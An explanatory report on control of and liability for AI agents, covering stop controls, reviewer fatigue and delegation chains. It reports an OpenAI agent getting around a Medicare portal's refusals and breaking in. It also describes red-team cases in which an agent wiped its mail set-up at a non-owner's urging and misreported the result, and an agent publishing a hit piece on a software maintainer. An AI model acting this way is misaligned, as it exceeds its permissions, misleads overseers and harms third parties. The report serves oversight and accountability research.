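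Twenty of the 30 agents have a documented way for the user to pause or stop them. Four others (Alibaba MobileAgent, HubSpot Breeze, IBM watsonx and n8n) have none, although they can run autonomously. Some business platforms only let a company stop every agent at once or withdraw the whole deployment. A company with ten agents on such a platform would have to halt all of them to stop one that was misbehaving, and it might well hesitate. In the formula, a stop control that can't target a single agent therefore lowers "willing", even if "effective" is 1.

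Monitoring is less consistent. Staufer and colleagues found that ten agents provided detailed records of their actions. Six provided summaries of the model's reasoning but no detailed records of tool use. Twelve offered no usage monitoring or only notified users when they reached a limit. Public documents for many business platforms don't make clear whether customers can monitor individual runs. Two browser agents, Browser Use and Perplexity's Comet, gave users no easy way to intervene or steer during a task.

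Outsiders learn even less about these agents. Only seven of the 30 have published, stable identifiers that let a website check which agent is visiting. For 21 agents, Staufer and colleagues found no documentation that the agent tells people by default that they are dealing with an AI.

Almost all the agents in the index depend on the GPT, Claude or Gemini models, so three developers have some control over most of these products. That control could be useful in an emergency, but a price rise, an outage or a mistaken cut-off at one developer would affect many owners at once. HubSpot's Breeze, which businesses use to build their own agents, shows how control is divided in an ordinary product. OpenAI supplies the models, HubSpot supplies the layer that directs them, and the customer configures the agent and decides whether its actions need approval. Customers can't inspect the model, and they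 may use their agents in ways HubSpot didn't anticipate.

### The Medicare portal

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into a website of Australia's public health insurance scheme, Medicare. OpenAI was both developer and operator, so the agent should have been easy to control, but nearly three months passed before anyone closed the portal.

The agent ran on an unreleased model and was researching public spending on medicines as part of an internal evaluation. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, which draws on almost 100 pages of official emails and messages, puts the break-in at around 4 to 5 am on 19 June in eastern Australia, which was still 18 June in the United States. Just after failing to get non-public data from another health agency, the agent turned to the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, a Services Australia portal that gives researchers aggregate figures.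 According to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*, the portal refused some of the agent's requests and the agent got around the refusal. OpenAI later told Services Australia that the model had read parts of internal program files and settings and created a small test file. OpenAI said it had found no evidence of access to patient records.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Who knew | Who could do what |
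|---|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent enters the portal | Apparently nobody | OpenAI could stop the agent, and Services Australia could close the portal |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the incident | OpenAI | OpenAI could warn the agency but not repair the portal |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails an inbox for public tip-offs | OpenAI | The agency could close the portal, but nobody there had read the email |
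| 11 September | Agency staff find the email | OpenAI and the agency | The agency could check the claim and close the portal |
| 15 September | The agency confirms the weakness and takes the portal offline | Also Australia's cyber intelligence agency | The agency uses its lever |
| 19 September | The Prime Minister's office and the AI Safety Institute hear of it | Also senior government | Ministers could question OpenAI and inform the public |
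| 24 September | Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announces the breach | The public | The government could order reviews and consider a prosecution |
| 6 October | OpenAI answers questions at a parliamentary hearing | The public | Parliament could question the company and press for new law |
| 10 November | The government accepts 18 recommendations | The public | Ministers could draft a law for 2027 |
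| 23 November | A minister releases the emails and messages | The public | Parliament could check the official account |

The portal stayed open for 88 days after the break-in. For the first 54, both OpenAI and Services Australia had controls that would have worked, but neither seems to have known that it needed to use them. The evidence was in OpenAI's records, but staff found it only when they reviewed past runs after the July attack by OpenAI agents on the AI platform Hugging Face. For the next 29 days, OpenAI knew about the break-in but had not yet told Services Australia, the only one of the two that could repair the portal. There was probably no agent left to stop by then, but anyone else could still have found the weakness. After OpenAI emailed the agency, it took five days to close the portal, including almost 36 hours before anyone there saw the message.

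OpenAI attributed the delay between discovering the incident and giving notice of it to "validating and investigating the facts", ITPro reported in *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised at the October hearing. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* reports his explanation that staff chose the inbox because they saw the incident as a technical matter and wanted to reach their technical counterparts.

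In Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*, Kwon agreed that the breach "might not have been discovered" without OpenAI's email. Services Australia had logs, which its staff later used to check that the agent had done no more than OpenAI described. Each side needed the other's records, and the agency had no reason to look at its own until OpenAI wrote to it.

Fortune (2026) reported that no American law required OpenAI to disclose such incidents. The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office within 15 days, and the gravest within two. A 15-day deadline counted from 12 August would have passed two weeks before OpenAI sent its email. It is less clear whether a breach that the Australian government called low-impact would count as serious.

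Kwon told the hearing that OpenAI now monitors models in real time during training, with an alarm for improper use of the internet, and notifies affected parties before it understands everything. KBC linked the monitoring to a second case, in which OpenAI alerted the state of New South Wales within 48 hours. But The News International's *OpenAI reveals new detail on Australia Medicare hack probe* dates an intrusion into a New South Wales government website to June. This seems to be the same case. If so, the 48 hours must run from when OpenAI found the intrusion in its records, so the alert is evidence of faster warning but little evidence of faster detection.

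Searching old records is also expensive. OpenAI was spending more than $500,000 a day to search 50 petabytes of them and was reviewing tests from as far back as November 2025, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026). By the inquiry's hearing, it had notified more than 100 organisations worldwide.

Under PM&C's *Terms of Reference* of 24 September, the government's review was to examine what AI companies must report and whether existing penalties deter them. Its full report remains unpublished, but Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026) quotes one recommendation, which is only to "consider" mandatory reporting with deadlines. Ministers went further when they accepted it. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* describes plans for a regulator that could penalise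 companies for failing to notify the government "rapidly". The federal police said they had received no formal report of a crime and had not opened a criminal investigation.

In other incidents the developer and the operator were different organisations. OpenAI has described security tests of its models by Britain's AI Security Institute and the testing company Irregular. The Institute deliberately gave the agents internet access, while Irregular meant to isolate them but misconfigured the environment. OpenAI built the models, but the testers ran the environments that determined whether the agents could reach the internet.

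### Should responsibility follow control?

One view is that whoever could have prevented the harm an agent causes should be held responsible for it. Blaming people who could have done nothing seems unfair and won't prevent the next accident. A party with some control over the agent can respond to the threat of liability by using that control sooner.

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 divides responsibility for a self-driving car between the person in the driver's seat and the company behind the self-driving feature. While an authorised feature is on, the person is immune from prosecution for the way the car drives. She must still insure the car, and if it asks her to take over, she becomes responsible for the driving after a set period. The company must keep the feature to the legal safety standard, and the regulator can fine the company or withdraw its authorisation.

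For an AI agent, the same approach would make the developer answer for flaws in the model and the operator for permissions that were too loose. The host would answer for very little until it received a complaint. The approach would also prevent a company from excusing itself by saying that the AI acted on its own, and the attorney Joanna Smykowski told Live Science that she doubts a company can avoid responsibility that way. The comparison with cars is limited, because the Act can specify who is in charge of a car at a given moment, while half a dozen parties may have partial control over an agent at the same time. A court would have to divide responsibility among them.

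A harder problem is that parties can choose how much control they have. In the invented example, a developer that publishes its weights cuts its own chance of stopping the agent from 0.45 to zero. If responsibility followed control, the developer would no longer be responsible, even though publishing the weights had halved the chance that the agent would be stopped. A host could likewise escape responsibility by deleting its logs, and an operator by no longer opening her inbox, because neither can control what they don't know about. Australia's home affairs minister, Tony Burke, said when announcing the country's plans that there should never be "an argument that someone didn't know the computer was loaded".

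The obvious fix is to count the control a party gave up as well as the control it still has. The publisher would then be responsible for the false story she let go out unread, as under the tracing condition. This works well for ignorance and neglect, but is less convincing for published weights, where giving up control is part of the benefit because researchers and small firms get a model nobody can take away from them. Making developers answer for everything strangers later do with a model could stop them from publishing weights. A fairer rule might hold developers responsible for what they could have foreseen and tested before release, and operators for the rest.

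The British Act partly avoids this problem because a company must accept continuing duties to get its feature authorised, so it can't give up its means of control and stay in the market. A developer needs no comparable authorisation to release something on a public download site.

The Australian review suggested a "failure to prevent" offence as another route to liability. According to Information Age, a company would commit the offence if it was responsible for developing a model that engaged in harmful conduct and it had not taken reasonable steps to prevent the harm. Because the offence would depend on who developed the model, a developer would not automatically escape liability by publishing the weights. The suggestion is only an option for agencies to consider, and as worded it covers developers but not operators or hosts. To decide what steps were reasonable in a case like the Medicare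 breach, a court would probably ask whether OpenAI could have had in June the real-time alarm that Kwon described in October.

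## Agents that have an owner but no one watching

Owners vary widely in how closely they watch their agents. OpenAI had the technical means to stop the agent that broke into the Medicare portal, but nobody there was watching it.

Owners watch their agents to very different degrees. Sometimes a person approves each action before the agent takes it, which makes the agent supervised. More often, the agent is unsupervised but owned: a person hears only about exceptions, such as a payment above fifty dollars or an angry subscriber, and the agent does everything else alone. Other agents are unwatched, meaning that a person's name is on the account but nobody would notice if the agent went wrong.

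### A test for "unwatched"

An outsider can't easily tell an unwatched agent from an unsupervised one, because most of the time nobody is looking at either. An agent is unwatched if a serious fault wouldn't reach someone able to act on it in time.

An alert hasn't reached anyone if it sits in a folder nobody opens. An assistant who sees the alert but has no password can't act on it, and neither can an owner who never learned how to stop the agent. How quickly someone needs to act depends on how soon the harm becomes permanent. The newsletter publisher can undo most of the damage from a false bankruptcy story if she corrects it by lunchtime. But if her agent also trades shares with the subscription money, it could lose everything before she wakes up, so the habits that are enough for watching the newsletter would leave the trading unwatched.

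She can run the test by having a friend send her ten mock complaints over two months, at times she doesn't know in advance, and record how long she takes to respond. If she aims to respond within 12 hours and does so for all seven weekday complaints but none of the three weekend ones, her agent is unwatched at weekends. Her average response time would not show this.

By this test, no one was watching the Medicare agent for break-ins, although OpenAI might have noticed a crashed run or an enormous bill within the hour.

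### Autonomy by design and attention in practice

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) grades agents by the role their design leaves to the user. Its hypothetical example is an agent asked to explain how generative AI has affected the American economy. The agent has the same model and tools at every level, and only the user's role changes.

| Level | User's role | Who does the work | What the user can do |
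|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | The user plans and works, and the agent helps on request | Decide every step |
| 2 | Collaborator | Both plan and work, often in parallel | Edit the plan or take over a task at any time |
| 3 | Consultant | The agent plans and works, and asks for advice | Pause the agent and request changes |
| 4 | Approver | The agent works alone unless it hits a blocker or a consequential action | Supply passwords, approve or reject |
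| 5 | Observer | The agent does everything | Read the logs and use an emergency off-switch |

"Operator" here means a user who drives the work, not the party that configures an agent and sets it running.

Feng and colleagues define autonomy as the extent to which an agent is designed to operate without its user. They distinguish autonomy from capability. A very capable agent that must consult its user before each action has little autonomy, while an agent that can only use a calculator has a lot if it runs all day in the background. They propose that an outside body test agents and certify the highest level of autonomy at which each may operate. Testers would first let the agent try a set of tasks alone, then add human help until it succeeded.

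The level describes how involved a user is meant to be, but she may be much less involved. Suppose the newsletter agent runs at level 4 and asks for approval of every payment above fifty dollars. If the publisher taps "yes" without reading, she might as well have a level 5 agent. An actual level 5 agent could be watched more closely than hers if someone read its logs all day, ready to switch it off. Both agents' certificates would be accurate, but an insurer couldn't tell from them which agent had a person paying attention. Feng and colleagues list "meaningless rubber stamping" among the open questions for level 4.

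According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a survey of such scales, fully autonomous agents are not yet in operation. That may be true of how developers intend agents to be used, but a level 4 agent can come close to full autonomy if its owner neglects it.

### How supervision thins

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) provides some of the best evidence on how closely users watch agents in real work. It draws on millions of interactions with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and with agents that customers built on Anthropic's Claude models. When the data was collected, Claude Code asked the user to approve each action by default, but users could let it run without asking. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let it run this way in roughly 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions the share was over 40%.

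Experienced users also interrupted more. They interrupted around 9% of the agent's turns, compared with 5% for people with around 10 sessions. A turn is one stretch of work before the agent stops. Anthropic's explanation is that with practice, users go from checking each action in advance to letting the agent work and stepping in when something needs redirecting.

That is plausible, but an interruption isn't always a sign of supervision. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, users were supplying technical context or corrections in 32% of cases. In another 17% Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7% the user had enough help to carry on alone. Anthropic acknowledges that experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more human input anyway. People who reach 750 sessions may also have been more trusting from the start than those who gave up after ten. The Decoder, a news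 site, concluded from the same figures that experienced users "don't intervene much more often".

The figures for customers' agents are less encouraging, with a human involved in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on the most complex. Claude classified the actions and sometimes recorded human involvement where there was none, so the true shares may be lower. All the data came from one company, and the findings about experience came from software work, where people can check results by running the code.

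Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts. That rate is weak evidence of whether users notice danger, since most prompts are harmless and a perfect reviewer would approve most of them too. In a direct test published in August 2026, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor and gave them coding work. The testers knew someone was evaluating them but not what for. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced one permission prompt with a plainly dangerous command.

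Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused the dangerous command. Early in a session they blocked about 17% of such commands, but after 50 or more prompts they blocked about 5%. An automatic classifier, which Anthropic calls auto mode, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. The testers caught six of the 116 it let through.

Anthropic used these results to justify making auto mode the default, so it had an interest in human reviewers doing badly. The testers also worked in a mock environment, and someone whose own customer database was at risk would probably review more carefully. But low stakes alone don't easily explain the decline within a session, because the stakes were just as low at the start.

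The two studies are compatible, since a user may approve commands by reflex and still watch the work closely enough to step in, as the February study suggests. But neither measured how often a user who has switched off approvals catches a serious fault, which the test for an unwatched agent requires.

Psychologists knew about this problem long before AI agents. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), a paper on how people oversee agents, cites aviation research on "automation-induced complacency", a term Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh used in 1993. In their flight-simulation experiments, people missed more failures when an automated system had been consistently reliable than when its reliability varied. Parasuraman and Manzey reviewed the later research in 2010 and concluded that complacency appears when other tasks compete for a person's attention, that it affects experts too, and that practice alone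 doesn't cure it. Publishing a newsletter is very different from flying a simulated plane, but the publisher also has other work to do and an agent that is nearly always right.

*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) argues that a safeguard that refers five hundred actions a day to a human reviewer can be less safe than one that refers five, because it exhausts the reviewer. Suppose, to take invented numbers, that an agent takes 500 actions a day, of which 10 are dangerous. If it refers the 50 that look riskiest, and these include 8 of the dangerous ones, a fresh reviewer who spots 80% of them stops an average of 6.4 a day. If it refers all 500, a tired reviewer who spots only 20% stops an average of 2. Choosing the riskiest 50 is also difficult. When the paper's reviewers labelled 125 actions by hand, they agreed only moderately about which were risky.

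People still read some requests. Claude Code's users rejected 39% of the plans it presented for approval, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. Plans give users more to consider, and there are far fewer plans than permission requests.

It is also hard to tell from outside when people have stopped paying attention. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses the term "oversight saturation" for agents outpacing the people who review them, and notes that this can go on for a long time before anything visibly fails. Someone could also cause the loss of attention deliberately. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* describes work at Google DeepMind that anticipates attacks meant to tire reviewers into approving whatever they are shown.

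### Agents of Chaos

In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira and colleagues studied what happens when people other than the owner give an agent instructions. They set up six agents, four running on Kimi K2.5 and two on Claude Opus 4.6. Each ran day and night on its own rented machine, with an email account, a place in a group chat and unrestricted use of the machine's command line. Each could also rewrite its own instructions. For two weeks, twenty AI researchers talked to the agents and tried to make them fail. The paper describes eleven cases in detail and reports at least ten significant security breaches.

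In the best-known case, a researcher named Natalie asked Ash, an agent that belonged to another researcher, Chris, to keep a made-up password secret. When Ash revealed that a secret existed, Natalie asked it to delete the email containing the password. Ash had no tool for deleting emails, but she kept pressing, and it proposed resetting the whole email account, which it called the "nuclear" option. It asked her to confirm, she did, and it checked a second time before wiping its mail set-up. When Chris found out, he wrote, "You broke my toy," and he had to reinstall the mail server by hand.

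Ash reported that it had deleted the secret, but it had destroyed only the set-up on its own machine, and Chris could still see the email in his mail provider's online mailbox. The approval step had partly worked, because a person confirmed the drastic action twice. But she wasn't the owner, who learned of the reset only after the damage was done.

In another case, a researcher who owned neither agent told Ash and a second agent, Flux, to answer each other's messages and end each reply with a question. They continued for at least nine days before an owner stepped in, and in that time they designed a protocol for coordinating with each other. The exchange used about 60,000 tokens (the word fragments that models process), few enough that an owner might not have noticed the cost on a monthly bill.

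The researchers got the idea from a false alarm. Flux had earlier seemed to be stuck in an endless exchange with another agent, and their owner panicked and took Flux down, but a person had been prompting them every few messages. The later runaway loop was real, and nobody stopped it for more than a week.

Ash's owner, Chris, could easily regain control once he was there. In a third case, a researcher named Alex rightly complained that Ash had published his name without permission, then used the complaint to extract larger and larger concessions. Ash agreed to leave the chat server and kept to that for over an hour, until Chris told it that the server was its own and that it could remove anyone who wanted it gone. Ash then said it would stay.

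Shapira and colleagues were looking for weaknesses, so their cases can't show how often agents fail. The agents also resisted some attacks, including more than 14 variations on fake administrator commands. The owners were probably more attentive than most, since they shared a chat server with their agents and expected trouble.

### The agent that attacked a maintainer

Scott Shambaugh is a volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, a free library for drawing charts in the programming language Python. In February 2026 an agent called MJ Rathbun proposed a small change to make the code faster, and he closed the proposal. In a passage quoted by Daring Fireball's *An OpenClaw AI Agent Wrote and Published a Hit Piece* (2026), he explains that the project requires any new code to have a human behind it who can show that they understand it. The software developer Simon Willison (2026) recounts that the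 agent responded with a link to a blog post it had written about Shambaugh. The post, about 1,100 words long, accused him of prejudice and "gatekeeping".

Nobody claimed the agent at first. *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, from Shambaugh's series of posts on The Shamblog, reconstructs the agent's activity from public records on the code-hosting site GitHub. The agent worked at regular intervals for 59 hours and published the attack eight hours in. A person directing every step would have had to stay awake throughout, but the pattern doesn't rule out someone giving one instruction and leaving the agent to run.

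Its operator later came forward anonymously. In the account reproduced on The Shamblog, the operator described a "social experiment" to see whether an agent could contribute to scientific software. The agent ran on OpenClaw, on a separate machine with its own accounts. The operator rotated between models from several companies so that no single company could see everything the agent did, which also made it harder for any of them to notice trouble. When the agent reported comments on its work, the operator usually replied with something like "you respond, dont ask me". The operator denied ordering the attack or reading it before it appeared. When the agent passed on the angry reactions, the operator told it to "act more professional".

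The agent kept running for six days after the attack, and the operator didn't explain why. Its personality file included an instruction not to back down and described it as a "scientific programming God". The agent could edit this file, and the operator claimed not to know when some of the lines had appeared.

All of this depends on a statement by someone who remains anonymous. One sentence in it reads "I did tell it what to say", presumably with a "not" missing. Shambaugh gives a 75% chance that the agent wrote and published the attack without direction, a 20% chance that the operator directed or approved it, and a 5% chance that a person was pretending to be an agent. 404 Media's *Ars Technica Pulls Article With AI Fabricated Quotes About AI Generated Article* is more cautious. It calls Rathbun an "alleged AI agent" and points out how much human activity has been mistaken for AI behaviour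 elsewhere.

If the operator's account is true, the agent was unwatched when it published the post. The period afterwards is harder to classify, because the operator knew about the fault and could have stopped the agent in a moment, but sent only a short rebuke and left both the agent and the post online. "Able to act" therefore has to include being willing to act, since an owner who reads every alert and does nothing protects other people no better than one who never reads them.

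### A management failure, or already out of control?

An unwatched agent can reasonably be treated as a management failure, because the agent itself doesn't need repair. Ash abandoned its plan to leave as soon as its owner objected, and Rathbun's account went quiet around the time Shambaugh asked the operator to shut it down. If the newsletter publisher hires someone to read her mail, her agent is no longer unwatched, even though its software hasn't changed.

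But the shipping line loses the same customers over a false story whether the publisher can't stop the agent or doesn't know that she needs to. A publisher who doesn't know she needs to step in isn't controlling the agent, just as a driver who has fallen asleep isn't controlling her car, even though the brakes still work.

The owner of an unwatched agent can still control it but isn't doing so, like a sleeping driver whose brakes work and who only needs to be woken. By Tkeshelashvili and colleagues' definition of loss of control, most unwatched agents are therefore not yet out of control, although some of the harm they do before anyone looks may be irreversible.

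The management view is less convincing about who is at fault, because it implies that a more careful person would have kept watching. Anthropic's testers were at their screens, and most of them approved the dangerous command anyway. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that the work wears people down, that "Oversight degrades the overseer". Rare emergencies need the most skill, but someone who has spent months approving routine actions has had little practice handling them. If a company asks one employee to approve 500 commands a day, replacing her with somebody more conscientious won't help much. The fault then lies with whoever designed the job, which often includes the company that built the agent.

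Anthropic concludes that rules shouldn't require a human to approve every action, only that people be in a position to monitor and intervene. The company sells agents and so has a commercial interest in this conclusion, but the evidence on tired reviewers supports it. An owner could comply with such a rule by having a dashboard that nobody opens, so the rule would need a test, such as planting faults and timing how long someone takes to respond.

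Prolonged neglect can also turn into a real loss of control. Passwords expire, and the one employee who understood the agent's instructions leaves. An owner who could have corrected the agent in a minute in January may need a week in December. One precaution is to let the agent's credentials lapse every month unless the owner renews them by answering a question about what the agent did that month. Owners would soon click a plain "renew" button without checking anything. A lapse is acceptable for an agent that sends a newsletter, but a hospital would need a second person on call before it let its scheduling agent stop that way.

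## Agents that delegate to other agents

An owner who watches her own agent closely can still lose track of a task when that agent delegates it to another. A delegation chain is a sequence in which each agent passes a task, and some of its authority, to the next. Delegation lets a general-purpose agent draw on skills it lacks. But each agent in the chain may have a different owner, and the person who wanted the work done may know about only the first agent.

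### One task, four agents

Suppose the newsletter publisher hears a rumour that a shipping line is going bankrupt. She tells her agent to find out by Friday whether it is true, so that she doesn't print another false story. The agent can spend up to $20. It must not contact anyone who does business with the shipping line, because asking about a bankruptcy could start a panic.

A user's agent might hire a research firm's agent, which hires a data company's agent, which hires a survey company's agent. Each agent writes the instructions for any agent it hires.

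| Handoff | Instruction | What goes missing |
|---|---|---|
| Publisher to newsletter agent | Find out whether the rumour is true, so that we don't print a false story. Spend up to $20. Contact nobody who deals with the company. | Nothing |
| Newsletter agent to research agent | Report on the company's finances for up to $20, without contacting anyone who deals with it. | The original purpose |
| Research agent to data agent | Find evidence that the company pays its bills late, for up to $12. | The limit on contacts |
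| Data agent to survey agent | Ask these 40 suppliers whether the company has paid them on time. | The record of who asked, and the ability to recall the task |

The research agent did not know the purpose of its task, so it could not know that evidence of solvency would be as useful to the publisher as evidence of trouble, and it asked only for evidence of trouble. The data agent never received the ban on contacting suppliers. The data agent gave the survey agent only its own company's name as the client.

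On Wednesday the publisher reads the shipping line's audited accounts, sees that the rumour is false and cancels the task. Her agent tells the research agent, which tells the data agent. But the data agent closed its file when it handed the question on, so the cancellation never reaches the survey agent, which emails 40 suppliers on Thursday. Several of them demand payment in advance, and the shipping line, though solvent, runs short of cash.

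Every agent followed the instruction it received, and any of the four losses could have happened at any handoff. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero of Google DeepMind, 2026) discusses this pattern using the term "zone of indifference", which in research on organisations means the range of orders that people carry out without thinking about them. Current AI models have a wide zone because they comply with almost anything their safety training doesn't rule out. In a long chain, small misunderstandings therefore pass from agent to agent unquestioned.

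Tomašev and colleagues want agents to stop and query a request that is technically safe but ambiguous in context. This would have helped at the second handoff, where the research agent could have asked what the report was for. It would have helped less at the last handoff, because the ban had disappeared by then and a survey agent has no obvious reason to query a request for a survey.

### How small losses add up

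The following illustrations use invented numbers.

*Illustration 1: a long chain.* Each handoff has a 0.95 probability of preserving the record of who asked, independently of the others. The chance that the record survives ten handoffs is 0.95¹⁰, or about 0.60. An investigator who starts at the far end would fail to reach the first person in about four cases out of ten, even though each company keeps 95% of its records. For the whole chain to be 95% reliable, each handoff would have to be about 99.5% reliable.

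*Illustration 2 (a wide tree).* One agent starts five others, each of those starts five more, and each of those does the same, making 1 + 5 + 25 + 125 = 156 agents. If the owner cancels the task and each agent that receives the order passes it to each of its five with probability 0.95, an average of about 20 agents never receive it. If the order fails to reach one of the five agents at the first level, that agent and the 30 below it keep working.

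Real failures are unlikely to be independent. Agents that run on the same model may shorten instructions in the same way, so the ban on contacting suppliers survives in nearly every branch or in almost none. An investigator may also be able to work around a missing record by following the payments.

### Nobody responsible, or nobody provably responsible

The shipping line wants to know who should pay for its loss, but it faces what the political theorist Dennis Thompson, in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980), called the problem of many hands. When many officials contribute in different ways to a government's decision, it is hard to hold any one of them responsible for the result. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum applied the problem to computers in 1996. She listed it as one of four barriers to accountability, along with bugs, people's habit of blaming the computer, and companies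 that own software without accepting liability for it (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society*, 2022).

Sometimes nobody is responsible for an outcome, which Braham and van Hees call a responsibility void in *Voids or Fragmentation*. On their account, a person is responsible for an outcome if she can act intentionally and tell right from wrong, her conduct helped to cause the outcome, and she had a reasonable alternative that was less likely to contribute to it. In their example, two friends arrange to meet but forget to say where. Each picks one of two equally likely places, and they miss each other. Each is responsible for where she went, but neither is responsible for the failed meeting, because going to the other place was no more likely to succeed.

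If all four owners had taken reasonable care, the shipping line could face a void, with no person responsible. For example, the newsletter agent might have relayed a ban on contacting "business partners", which the research agent took to mean customers but not suppliers. Software would then have made the choice that mattered, but Braham and van Hees assign responsibility only to individual people.

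In other cases somebody is responsible but outsiders can't prove it. For example, an engineer at the research firm might set its agent to drop clients' restrictions because shorter instructions cost less to process. She would meet all three conditions. If the firm deleted its logs after 30 days and the shipping line complained on day 40, she would still be responsible, but no outsider could show it.

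Better records would expose the engineer, but in the case of the misread phrase they would only make it clearer that nobody was at fault. The remedy there is for someone to accept responsibility beforehand. In *Responsibility for Failures of Government* (2014), Thompson proposes appointing overseers who must monitor how an organisation works and correct its defects. If they neglect that duty, people know whom to blame, even if many people contributed to the failure. A chain of four companies has no common management that could appoint an overseer, so each company would need its own, or the contracts between them would have to name one.

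Braham and van Hees prove that, under quite general conditions, if no single person can dictate the outcome, a set of rules can prevent voids only by allowing responsibility to fragment. Responsibility fragments when different people answer for different features of the same outcome. The publisher might answer for letting her agent hire others, the data company for approaching suppliers, and the survey company for having no way to cancel. This seems fair to each of them, but the shipping line may have to bring three claims to recover one loss.

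### Where agency law fits badly

Economists and lawyers have long studied people who act for others. In a principal-agent problem, a principal delegates work to someone who may have different aims and usually knows more about it. For example, a landlord can't easily tell whether a letting agent showed the flat to ten people or two. The usual remedies are monitoring, rewards and penalties.

*Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems* (Gabison and Xian, 2025) applies this analysis to systems built on language models. Monitoring is hard because a model may tell its principal what she wants to hear. The effect of rewards and penalties is also uncertain, because the principal would have to know what "motivates" the agent or assume that it responds to incentives as a person does. Tomašev and colleagues add that most current agents arguably have no hidden aims, but an agent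 can still do damage by pursuing a badly specified goal.

Gabison and Xian identify several ways American law can hold a principal liable for what an agent does. She can be liable for negligent selection if she chose the agent without reasonable checks, or for negligent supervision if she failed to monitor or control it reasonably. Vicarious liability doesn't depend on her own carelessness. An employer, for example, is liable for wrongs that an employee commits within the scope of the job. Vicarious liability generally doesn't extend to independent contractors, so courts look at how much control the principal had over the agent.

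When the publisher chooses her own agent, the question would be whether she chose it properly. Once that agent chooses others, Gabison and Xian think a court is more likely to ask whether she supervised it properly. The required supervision depends on the stakes, so an agent that designs a public library and orders the building materials needs closer supervision than one that books a holiday.

Supervision gets harder with each delegation, because the principal learns about later agents only through the first. But holding only the first agent's owner liable would give the other companies little reason to improve theirs. When a court can't separate the causes of a loss, it may hold every party liable for the full amount, which lets the victim choose whom to sue. This would help the shipping line, but it might bankrupt the survey company over a restriction that the research firm dropped.

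Agency law developed for people and companies, and the AI agents in the middle of this chain are neither. An agency relationship requires both sides to agree, and Gabison and Xian argue that current AI agents can't genuinely agree. Vicarious liability normally starts with a wrong by the employee, so a court would have to decide whether software can commit one. An AI agent also can't be sued or pay damages.

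These gaps matter most when a liability claim has to pass along the chain. Tomašev and colleagues propose that if agent A delegates to B and B delegates to C, A should hold B liable for C's mistakes, and B should then recover from C. This works if each agent has a company with a contract behind it. It is less reliable if the newsletter agent found the research agent on an online marketplace and no person at either company has read the terms.

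Courts can avoid some of these difficulties by treating an agent as part of the business that runs it. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) discusses a case in which Air Canada denied liability for what its chatbot had told a customer. The airline lost because the chatbot was part of its service. The ruling would help a subscriber whom the newsletter agent misled, but it doesn't settle whether the publisher is liable for a survey company's agent. The doctrine of apparent authority makes a principal responsible for acts that a reasonable outsider would think she had authorised. But the suppliers had never heard of the publisher, so they can't have relied on her authority.

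A more radical remedy is to give some agents a limited legal personality. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2025) compares this with maritime law, under which a court can seize a ship and sell it to pay a claim when the owner is out of reach. Legal personality would add little in the publisher's chain, where every agent belongs to a company that the shipping line could sue. It might make things worse if a company could leave the claim to an agent that had no money to pay it.

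### Credentials that narrow and expire

The publisher's ban on contacting suppliers disappeared because it was ordinary text, which the next agent could shorten. Several proposals would put such limits into a credential that the next agent can't rewrite.

Many websites already let people delegate access through a standard called OAuth 2.0, which lets a calendar app read a user's flight bookings without their airline password. According to *AI Identity* (2026), a review of identity standards for agents, OAuth is designed for a single handoff with a person present to consent. Using it unchanged for agents leads people to let agents act under the person's own login or to give them overly broad access. A newer kind of token identifies the user and the acting agent in separate fields, so a website can check both.

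South and colleagues extend the same standards with three linked tokens. The first identifies the user and the second the agent. The user signs the third, the delegation token, which refers to the other two and lists what the agent may do and until when. Anyone who receives the delegation token can verify that they are dealing with an AI agent authorised by a particular person, and that the permission covers the request. If someone changes the terms, the signature no longer matches.

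They also describe how one agent could pass a limit to another. A project-management agent asks an accounting agent for financial data and describes in plain English what it is allowed to see. The accounting agent replies with an exact version of that limit, such as read-only access to two columns of one dataset, and either the user or the first agent approves it. In the publisher's chain, the research agent would have had to state, before starting work, who it thought it could contact.

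Each agent should also pass on only permissions it has received, so that no agent in the chain can do anything the publisher did not allow. *OpenID Connect for Agents (OIDC-A) 1.0* (2025), a proposed standard, requires services to check this for the whole chain and lets them cap its length. Tomašev and colleagues suggest tokens that each agent can restrict further before passing them on, for instance by limiting the next agent to reading a single folder.

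| Mechanism | What it secures | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Signed credential | Proof of who authorised the agent and on what terms | Whether the agent understood the task |
| Narrowing authority | No agent gets more access than the one that hired it | Harm within the permitted access |
| Expiry | Access ends even if nobody cancels it | Anything the agent does before the deadline |
| Revocation down the chain | The owner can withdraw access early | Services that don't check, and effects already in progress |
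| Signed reports on subcontractors | A record of who vouched for the work | Whether they checked it properly |

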